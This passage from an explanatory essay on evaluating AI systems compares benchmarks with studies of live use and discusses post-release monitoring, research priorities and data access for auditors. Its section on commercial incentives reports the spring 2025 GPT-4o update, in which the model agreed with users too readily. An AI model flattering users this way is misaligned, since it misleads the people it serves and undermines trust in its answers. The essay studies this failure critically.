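Benchmarks remain useful, as Kasneci and Kasneci accept. A developer can give the same 1,000 questions to ten versions of a model and compare the results before anyone outside the company is at risk. A study of live use takes longer, and its users and tasks may differ from those in the next study. The product may also change before the results appear, as happened during the Oxford trial.

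Benchmarks can also measure more than average accuracy. Rabanser and colleagues repeated tasks, reworded instructions and made tools fail on purpose. Most models coped well with the tool failures, but many did worse with the reworded instructions. Developers could run such tests routinely for little more than the cost of extra computing.

Even a cheap benchmark needs checking. One that Rabanser and colleagues used simulates airline customer service. Earlier researchers had found errors in 24 of its 50 tasks, so an agent that answered one of those 24 correctly could lose marks and also appear overconfident. Rabanser and colleagues therefore used only the other 26.

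Companies also study what happens after release. Anthropic uses Clio to study conversations and has published reports on misuse of its models, and Waymo published an account of the San Francisco blackout. Staufer and colleagues found that 18 of the 30 agents had programmes through which outsiders could report security flaws. The criticism that developers look only at performance before release is therefore too strong, but each company decides what to study and how much to reveal. Strauss and colleagues note that Clio covered people who used Anthropic's own app but not those who reached its models through other businesses' products.

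### Commercial incentives and confidentiality

OpenAI's spring 2025 update to GPT-4o shows how a company can favour a measure that misses harm. Users complained that the updated model agreed with them too readily, a fault known as sycophancy. According to the AI Disclosures Project's account of OpenAI's post-mortem, some expert testers had doubts, but the company gave more weight to positive results from A/B tests, which compare how users respond to two versions. OpenAI admitted, "We also didn't have specific deployment evaluations tracking sycophancy".

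The AI Disclosures Project attributes the episode to competition for market share, but it also quotes the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, who considers it an honest technical mistake. The post-mortem isn't enough to establish the motive, but it shows that OpenAI measured whether users liked the new version and didn't track whether it flattered them.

Companies devoted about 1.6% of their generative AI papers to accuracy problems such as invented facts and coding errors, twice the universities' share. They devoted 0.5% to misinformation, about a third of the universities' share. This pattern is consistent with commercial interests shaping research, because paying customers notice inaccurate answers, whereas misinformation often harms other people. The numbers are small, however, with only 24 company papers on accuracy and eight on misinformation.

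Commercial interests also can't explain why universities devoted only 6% of their papers to the eight high-risk subjects. Strauss and colleagues point to a lack of data. Companies hold the records of how people use their products, and outside researchers usually have to work with public incident reports or small collections of conversations.

Companies have reasons to keep these records private. Someone could use the logs to sue the company, or a competitor could use them to copy its product. Waymo called its rate of remote-assistance requests a trade secret. Some secrecy also protects users' privacy.

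Strauss and colleagues propose different levels of access for high-risk uses. Approved academics would see limited samples, accredited auditors would see more under confidentiality agreements, and regulators could demand further records. Companies that took part would receive some protection from lawsuits, as US banks do when they report suspicious transactions in good faith.

Logs of approvals would help outsiders investigate errors that have already come to light, but outsiders could not calculate the reviewers' error-detection rate from the logs alone. An auditor would also need permission to plant errors or to have experts re-check a sample of the outputs that people had approved.
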